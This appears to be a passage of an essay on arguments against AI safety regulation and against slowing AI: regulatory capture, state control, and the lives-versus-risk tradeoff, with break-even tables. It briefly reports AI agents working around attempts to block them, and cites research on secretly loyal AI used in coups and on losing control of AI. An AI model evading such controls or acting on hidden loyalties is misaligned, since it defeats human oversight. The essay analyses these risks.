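The source of a claim does matter when people have to take somebody's word for it. Coxon's short time at the company is a reason to give less weight to his account of what his colleagues believe. But anyone can check the case for instrumental convergence, including the arithmetic of the delivery robot, without knowing who funded it. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

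Andreessen writes of those who warn about AI that it is not enough to "impugn their motives", and he promises to consider their arguments on the merits. He also concedes that a moral panic may start from "a legitimate concern", and that many new technologies have had bad results. He complains that hysteria makes it harder to deal with serious problems.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Warnings about extinction might still crowd out other business in a parliament, because legislators have limited time.

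### Whether the fear can be tested

Andreessen's most substantial objection is that people worried about AI are "non-scientific". He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was close. He says they usually answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!"

That answer is a bad one because people can use it to keep an alarm going forever. It has also been given before. Orben quotes a 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics* that urged doctors not to play down the effects of television on children just because the literature lacked statistically validated research.

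The prediction that AI will kill everyone rests on claims that researchers can test, even though nobody can test the prediction itself by waiting to see. These include the claims that training can produce goals the developers did not intend and that AI agents will work around attempts to stop them. In June 2023 the support for these claims was mostly theoretical, so Andreessen's complaint had some merit. Researchers have since found evidence both for and against the worriers' claims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no drive to survive, but they did work around OpenAI's attempts to block them, which counts against Andreessen.

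Developers have also tried to answer his question about how to recognize danger. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that listed capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, and other companies then published similar policies. Critics doubt that the thresholds are set correctly or that the companies will respect them, but the thresholds are the kind of warning line he said was missing.

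The claim that fear of AI is a panic can also be tested by asking what would count against it. If people treat calm as a sign that there is no problem and alarm as a sign of hysteria, no public reaction could count against the claim. Sacks avoids this problem by saying he is open to evidence, and in the same Fox Business interview he described Anthropic's Mythos as being "at the level of a cyber weapon".

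## The claim that safety rules serve incumbents and governments

Andreessen and Sacks think acting on warnings about AI could be a mistake even if the people giving them are sincere and right, because others would collect the benefits. In one version of this argument, the largest AI companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. In another, governments would use the rules to gain control over AI and, through it, over people.

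### Bootleggers and Baptists

The argument about companies comes from economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the American economist Bruce Yandle recalls that when he took a government job reviewing proposed regulations in 1976, some companies were afraid he would abolish costly rules. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it can protect them from competition and new technology. London's weavers, for example, obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth to match the London standard.

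Yandle named his theory after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign publicly for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them because they profit from having no legal competition on Sundays. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Andreessen applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists argument to AI in his June 2023 essay, using Prohibition as his example instead of Sunday closing laws. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is an existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open-source software. He adds that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too.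 Alan Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gives for this claim and found a Stanford project that reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

Andreessen's main example of capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it was meant to restrain, is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis. He writes that the big banks co-opted it and that those that were "too big to fail" in 2008 are now "much, much larger". He is right in dollar terms. JPMorgan Chase, the largest, had assets of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 and $3.9 trillion at the end of 2023. As a share of annual American output, however, its assets fell from about 15% to 14%. The big banks also fought much of the law, though some still profited from it. In 2015 the head of Goldman Sachs told investors that regulation and technology had raised the barriers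 to entering the business.

Companies can also capture the process of removing rules. Silicon Valley Bank, which served many venture-backed startups, lobbied to raise the size threshold for Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision. Congress raised the threshold in 2018, the bank failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed looser supervision in its review. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, applies Yandle's theory to deregulation and calls the phenomenon universal.

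In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz turned the capture argument into a political program for "Little Tech", their name for technology startups, as opposed to the established companies of Big Tech. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. It describes how successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking rules that new competitors cannot meet. Andreessen and Horowitz promise to support politicians who help Little Tech and oppose those who don't, regardless of their party or positions on other issues. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, matter to this program because startups can build on them without paying a large laboratory for access.

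### What the theory predicts

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of sales for a laboratory with $10 billion in annual sales, but half of sales for a startup with $10 million. If the rule drove out startups that would have taken 1% of the laboratory's sales, the laboratory would pay $5 million to keep $100 million in sales. Large laboratories should therefore favor costly rules, and startups should oppose them.

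The prediction changes if the rule exempts small developers. The laboratory still pays $5 million while its smaller rivals pay nothing, so the laboratory has a reason to oppose the rule. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to check who must comply.

### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and new versions of those models if the additional training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical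 harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

The sponsors of SB 1047 were advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), lists the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations among the opponents. OpenAI, Google and Meta also resisted the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned a large AI developer, supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, criticized it (JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*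 (2024)). Y Combinator, which funds early-stage startups, opposed the bill, as did a16z.

The simple capture theory explains these positions poorly, since most of the large companies fought a rule that was supposed to protect them. The exemption for startups helps explain the large companies' opposition, but it leaves the startups' own opposition unexplained. In Yandle's example, the bootleggers gain because the law closes their competitors but not them. The startups exempt from SB 1047 were in the same position, yet many opposed the bill.

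a16z argued that the bill would burden startups, discourage companies from releasing open models and expose developers to criminal penalties. Wiener disputed several such claims in a July letter to a16z and Y Combinator. The criminal penalty was for perjury, so it applied to people who lied to the state about safety, not to developers who failed to foresee a misuse. Legislators later removed the penalty.

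On the burden for startups, the committee's analysis called the requirements "not onerous" and stressed the $100 million threshold. The supporters' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that most startups would have few or no new duties. This was nearly right, but the June version set no minimum cost for modified models. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, and the figure would have fallen as computing got cheaper. The $10 million minimum in the final text fixed this. A few startups could still have crossed the main threshold, but a company that can spend $100 million training one model can afford an auditor. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion that September from investors including a16z.

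The complaint about open models had more substance. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, although some opponents feared that it required a "kill switch" in every copy. But developers had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harms, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious company might have kept such a model to itself, leaving startups with less to build on. Supporters could reply that a developer should hesitate before releasing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The two sides disagreed about how likely that was and how much the lost openness was worth, and the capture theory can't settle either question.

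The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. He also thought it should have taken into account whether people were using a model in high-risk settings. His first objection was almost the opposite of the Little Tech complaint, since a law that met it would have covered more small companies. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media.

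### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, exactly a year later. It drops the outside audits and the general duty to prevent critical harms. Instead, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish and report serious incidents. They also may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. Most of these duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. She also got the legislature to remove its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

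| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed, to take effect in January 2027 |

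Federal preemption, which means federal action that overrides state laws, could still undo both laws.

In October 2025, a month after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Sacks accused the company of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. The description of a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), his podcast conversation with Andreessen and Horowitz, likewise mentions a "regulatory capture playbook" that certain AI companies are pushing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. Anthropic's revenue was far above the threshold, so the law still applied to it.

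That reply addresses the charge about startups, but Anthropic could gain in other ways. It already published most of what SB 53 requires, so the law added little to its obligations while forcing large rivals such as Meta and xAI to do the same. A company that markets itself as careful may also benefit when the law requires care. These are real motives, but they don't resemble a plan to shut out small companies. a16z's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, conceded that SB 53 made some allowance for startups, but still warned that it could squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies. Anyone who predicts this harm regardless of the exemptions needs to explain how it would reach exempt companies.

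### When the Baptists are right

Yandle's theory is about who gains from a rule. It does not imply that the rule is unnecessary, and Andreessen accepts this when he writes that bootleggers win "even when the Baptists are right". For example, DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, resisted regulation for years. It came to support international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. DuPont stood to profit from the treaty that saved the ozone layer, but the old chemicals were still harmful, and it would have been absurd to keep using them just to deny DuPont that profit.

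Evidence of regulatory capture is a reason to write a rule differently, for instance with an exemption for small companies. It is a reason to have no rule only if every workable version would do more harm than good, and showing that requires an estimate of the danger from AI. How much a speaker's own stakes should count against their claims is a separate question, and it applies to startup investors as well as the heads of laboratories.

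### Safety as a route to political control

Sacks also fears the state. On the a16z podcast he warned of "Orwellian" AI, meaning systems that lie to people and rewrite history to suit whoever is in power, and said people should worry about *1984* rather than *The Terminator*. His main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which he thought would push developers to build political views into their models. But that law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and someone could oppose it while still wanting laboratories' models tested for dangerous capabilities.

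He returned to the subject in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax on their stock. Sacks blamed the proposal's appeal on the companies' chief executives, who had kept predicting massive job losses. He joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). But he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. According to *David Sacks Warns Government AI Control Could Create 'CCP-Style Social Credit System'* (2026), he expected government-controlled AI to be used for surveillance and censorship, saying it "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality".

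Warnings of extinction played little part in this case, though frightening forecasts can help a government claim new powers, as wars and terrorist attacks often have. Sanders argued that AI companies had built their products from humanity's collective knowledge and owed the public a share. Later on the day of Sacks's post, Donald Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" in which the public would benefit from the companies' success, and Trump has dismissed the fear that AI will destroy humanity. Governments want a role in any technology that is lucrative and powerful enough, whether or not anyone calls it dangerous.

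### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel took the fear of political control much further. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who deceives and rules the world before its end. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which reports on recordings of them, Thiel said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires" because, in his account, they argue for world government to stop science.

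Without the theology, Thiel's argument begins with people's fear of catastrophes that no single country can prevent. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that the "default political solution" to such risks is "one-world governance", a passage Lonsdale quotes in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. In Thiel's view, a world government strong enough to stop dangerous research everywhere would leave nobody outside it to resist and nowhere to escape to. He connects this with a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which sudden destruction comes while people are saying "peace and safety". He sees early signs of such a system in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions.

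Thiel doesn't seem to think the other dangers are imaginary. According to an attendee's notes from the first lecture, reported by ACTS Social, he added the Antichrist to complete a list of "secular apocalyptic fears". In an earlier interview for the Hoover Institution, he discussed both Armageddon and a one-world state as dangers. He is right to group them under the usual definition of existential risk, because humanity would permanently lose control of its future under a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Bostrom's own writing on the subject includes that possibility.

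Thiel also has some evidence for his view of his opponents, such as Yudkowsky's call for an international ban backed by force. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom concludes that if some future invention let almost anybody destroy civilization, only intensive surveillance and effective global governance might prevent it. But he presents this as a conditional and discusses how despots could abuse such powers. He doesn't want to stop science, and has said elsewhere that never developing advanced AI would be a tragedy.

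The argument is weakest where it moves from shared danger to world government. Nearly every country has joined the ozone treaty, and most accept international inspections of their nuclear material, without giving up their independence. A treaty on AI might need more intrusive inspections than either, but people can debate the inspectors' powers without treating those who propose a treaty as servants of the Antichrist.

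Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 (Fortune (2026)) and published a second essay on the subject that summer with Sam Wolfe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, accepts that the theology may be sincere but notes that this Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. His better objection is that the theory closes the debate, because if a call for safety marks someone as an unwitting legionnaire of the Antichrist, no proposal to regulate AI can be judged on its merits.

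### Power without regulation

Leaving AI companies unregulated also gives them power. Reason notes that Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use surveillance technology from Thiel's company, Palantir. A company can also "curate reality" without help from the state. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects.

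The larger worry is that AI could remove an old check on tyranny. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders, and AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues argue that a head of state or the leader of an AI company could seize power this way, perhaps with systems secretly trained to be loyal to one person. The precautions they recommend include outside testing and disclosure rules, so on their view some safety rules protect people from tyranny.

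According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 that it was up to developers to ensure that their technology was safe, and when some of them proposed a coordinated slowdown, he asked why they needed the government's permission. Leaving safety to developers keeps the state from gaining power over AI, but it also lets the laboratories he accuses of manipulating the public judge their own products.

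How much power a government gains depends on the rule. State ownership would give officials direct influence over the output of AI systems, and Sacks's fear of it is reasonable. Licensing gives them less, though a hostile regulator could still withhold approval from a company it disliked. Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. SB 53 doesn't even require a license. It makes the largest developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and gives California no control over their models' output.

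## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that if people stop an AI from existing, the deaths it would have prevented are "a form of murder".

This combines an empirical claim, that more people will die if AI is delayed, with a moral one, that causing the delay is like killing them. The moral claim could be false even if the empirical one is true. For example, people may die waiting for a vaccine during an extra year of testing, but hardly anyone would call the testers murderers.

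### Is causing a delay like killing?

Many philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to throw a rope to someone who has fallen in. On this view, a company that could develop a life-saving AI and doesn't has at most allowed people to die.

However, Andreessen is accusing people who would stop others from building AI. Stopping them is more like pulling the rope out of a rescuer's hands, which is much closer to killing than walking past is. But pulling the rope away is right if there is a serious chance that it is a live power cable. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. If it had been harmless,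 Kelsey's delay would have kept a safe sedative from patients for a time, but it would not have been a crime against them.

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, distinguishes harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory may know that people living nearby will die, while a pilot who bombs the same people to spread terror needs them to die for the plan to work. Supporters of a pause in AI development would be delighted if nobody died during it, so "murder" is the wrong word for what they propose. The pause could still be wrong, because the doctrine excuses foreseen deaths only if the good at stake is large enough to justify them. An official who held up a cure for no good reason would be doing something terrible without intending anyone's death.

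Some philosophers reject both distinctions and judge actions only by their results. Andreessen could take that view, but he would then have to count deaths caused by haste the same way. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, a blog commentary, points out that he doesn't describe deaths caused by a lack of oversight as murder. If the distinction between doing and allowing does matter, it counts against him, because a company whose AI kills people has done more than fail to save them.

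### How much safety a delay has to buy

Whether a delay is justified therefore depends mostly on how many lives it costs and how many it saves. About 62 million people die each year, and about 8.3 billion are alive. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a one-year delay costs 6.2 million lives, more than the population of Denmark. The delay also saves lives on average if it makes extinction less likely. Counting only people now alive, it is worthwhile if

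reduction in the chance of extinction > (share of deaths AI would prevent × 62 million) / 8.3 billion

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |

The calculation counts every life equally, regardless of age. Most people who die in a given year are old, so if AI cured diseases but didn't slow aging, counting years of life instead would make the delay look less harmful. If AI abolished aging, the old would have about as many years to gain as the young, and counting lives would be roughly right.

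Andreessen's claim about "any deceleration" holds only if the risk of catastrophe is close to zero or a delay would remove almost none of it. Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, and if he is right, even eliminating it would not justify a one-year delay of an AI that prevented a tenth of deaths. But if the risk is 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers, a one-year delay would break even if it removed 1.5% of that risk when AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, or 15% of it when AI would prevent them all.

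Nobody knows how much a one-year delay would reduce the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates a reduction of about 1%. If that means one percentage point, it would exceed every threshold in the table. If it means 1% of the risk, and the risk is 10%, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points, which exceeds the threshold if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths but not if it would prevent them all.

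Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works through a more detailed scenario based on the AI Futures Project's guesses. At full speed, the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI is 75%. A company could instead devote its computing power to safety research first and then follow its original development path, finishing at most a year late. Because computing power grows, a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can spend much of the rest on safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the guesses imply.

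That reduction of 67 points is about 90 times the highest threshold in the table, although losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan says nobody knows. If the research is unproductive, the same protection could take years.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

The break-even calculation leaves out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom started from a premise that an accelerationist might like, which is that any delay in settling space is an enormous loss. He estimated that each second of delay loses the potential for at least a hundred trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up less than 1% of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that, for someone who wants to maximize total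 happiness, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Most people don't think that failing to create a happy person is as bad as letting someone die, so they can reject Bostrom's conclusion. But giving even a little weight to future people makes a delay easier to justify. Andreessen wants humanity to grow to 50 billion or more, so he can hardly say that future people don't matter.

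### What wealth and longer lives are worth

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for such benefits. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses when to stop using it.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual methods, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six times annual consumption, which is an expected loss of 6% of annual consumption, in return for a 10% gain. The trade is worth making at first, but people value life more relative to extra consumption as they get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

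How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists represent by a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has an upper limit. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start, because the first year brings a 12% loss from the risk and only a 10% gain.

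Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show what the answer depends on. He builds a second model, in which extinction is a one-time risk and AI may lengthen life. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite wealth at once, same lifespan | Infinite wealth at once, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
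| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth is hardly worth any risk of extinction, but doubling the human lifespan is worth a risk of more than one in four. Andreessen's argument is therefore stronger when he appeals to lives than when he appeals to growth. The model also implies that rich people should accept less risk in exchange for wealth than poor people, because extra money matters less to the rich, and that billionaires should be among the most cautious.

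These figures compare using AI with never using it. Someone might accept a 25% risk if the only alternative were to give up AI forever, and still prefer to wait a few years if that would lower the risk to 10%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction worse, and would accept less risk than the table shows.

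### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom returned to the subject more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), this time counting only people who are already alive. He makes a more careful case for speed than anything in the manifesto, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say this will happen if nobody builds it.

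Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average, and superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, x must be below 33%.

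As with Jones's figures, 97% is the limit when the alternative is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. His basic model recommends launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is people's annual risk of death before superintelligence, m₁ is the risk afterwards, and r is the rate at which the danger from AI is falling. Some of the waiting times, from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on a forum, are:

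| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is best when the danger is large and safety research reduces it fast enough to justify the delay. So even this case for speed contradicts Andreessen's claim that any deceleration costs lives, unless the danger is small or safety research makes little progress.

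The basic model also exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. Its average of 40 more years of life comes from assuming that one person in 40 dies every year. That would be about 207 million deaths in the first year, more than three times Bostrom's own figure for the real number, 170,000 a day. The average is reasonable, but the assumed death rate is too high for the early years because many people alive today are young and will die decades from now.

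The assumed death rate greatly affects how long the model says to wait. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and since they would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, the loss is also about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the optimal wait is only eight months. At the real death rate, the loss is about 0.6 points, and the same formula gives an optimal wait of about ten years, even allowing for the population getting older. If the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is still optimal at the real death rate, but barely.

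In a more realistic version of the model, the best time to pause is after developers have built a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself. The recommended pauses often last from a few months to a little over a year. Bostrom summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It favors speed today but requires companies to pause when competition and potential profits are likely to be greatest.

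Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong may support Andreessen's argument more than the models do. If governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when a pause is needed. Work may move to military programs or to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary halt might also become permanent. Each of these could mean that a delay adds little safety, or even makes AI more dangerous, though they are also reasons to design a pause carefully.

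Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote that the paper argues for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper mostly favors speed, but Bostrom says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a note on the forum version, he adds that he planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing existential risk, but left it out because the paper was getting too long. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that this analysis would favor much longer delays.

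### Growing out of danger

Another argument for speed starts with dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but bring a safer period closer.

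Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Suppose that existing technologies have a 0.1% chance each year of causing extinction, and that humanity will be safe after another century of progress at the current rate. The total risk is then about 9.5%. Doubling the rate of progress would shorten the dangerous period to 50 years and reduce the risk to about 4.9%. Wealth also lowers risk, since richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Economists call the resulting rise and fall in risk a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern some have found in pollution. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

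This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI. The 2024 paper considers acceleration that is neutral between sectors, whereas companies racing to build more capable AI may outpace research on how to control it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make exceptions for extreme policy failures and cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk.

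AI may well be such a case. Gan uses a distinction from Bostrom's earlier work between the danger of having a technology around, which builds up over time, and the danger of taking the next step, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. Moving faster reduces the first danger because people spend less time at each level of technology, but it doesn't reduce the second and leaves less time to prepare for each step.

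The other dangers would also have to be large to justify hurrying. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses an estimate that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. Spread evenly, that is 0.001 percentage points a year. In most versions of the break-even calculation, a one-year delay would have to reduce AI risk by many times that amount to be justified. The estimate is very uncertain, but the true risk would have to be dozens of times higher to make much difference.

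### Which AI saves lives

AI is already producing medical benefits. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a large final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for a deadly form of lung scarring. The company used AI to find the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out an average of 20 milliliters less. That trial was small, and the new one will be a much better test.

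The following month, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, and in 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%. The study did not measure whether patients live longer when their doctors use the system, but wrong diagnoses kill many people, so the potential benefit is large.

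When the manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. 404 Media likewise accused Andreessen of attacking a strawman. The March 2023 open letter had asked companies to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have affected existing models or most specialized medical AI.

Such a pause would have done little to delay rentosertib. Insilico chose the molecule in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and has spent most of the years since then testing it. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years. Insilico needs patients, doctors and time to finish the trial, which a more capable chatbot would not provide.

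MAI-DxO is better evidence for Andreessen's claim. Microsoft's 2025 version coordinated general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's o3, and its accuracy depended on how good they were. If general models had stopped improving in 2023, medicine would probably have lost something. But a pause today would leave doctors with models that already outperform them on these tests, and hospitals could spend the pause learning to use the models safely.

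A long halt could still lead to many deaths if only much more capable AI can discover how to cure cancer or stop aging. Andreessen's claim is most plausible in that case, though the benefits would still take time to arrive. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of general intelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then must reach people around the world.

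He also points out that waiting would do much less harm if medicine did advance quickly without superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer. So success with specialized medical AI would weaken the case for rushing to build more powerful systems.

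Andreessen now blames health care's slow progress on legal restrictions rather than limits on AI development. At a San Francisco Fed conference in November 2026, he said that health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change" and that the economy might continue to stagnate, according to Brown (2026), in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI*. He also predicted that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic effects. Since July 2026 he has helped lead a Federal Reserve task force on how AI will affect productivity and jobs. Charles Jones, on leave from Stanford at Anthropic, is another of its three leaders, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*.

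If he is right, even a very capable AI would prevent few deaths in its first years, so fewer people would die because of a delay. Suppose the barriers in health care meant that AI could prevent only 1% of deaths. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points. Andreessen could reply that governments should remove those barriers as well. That might save many lives, but governments could do it while still limiting the most dangerous AI systems.

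He may overstate the barriers. At the same conference, Erik Wexler, who runs the Providence hospital network, said AI tools that transcribe appointments save some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day.

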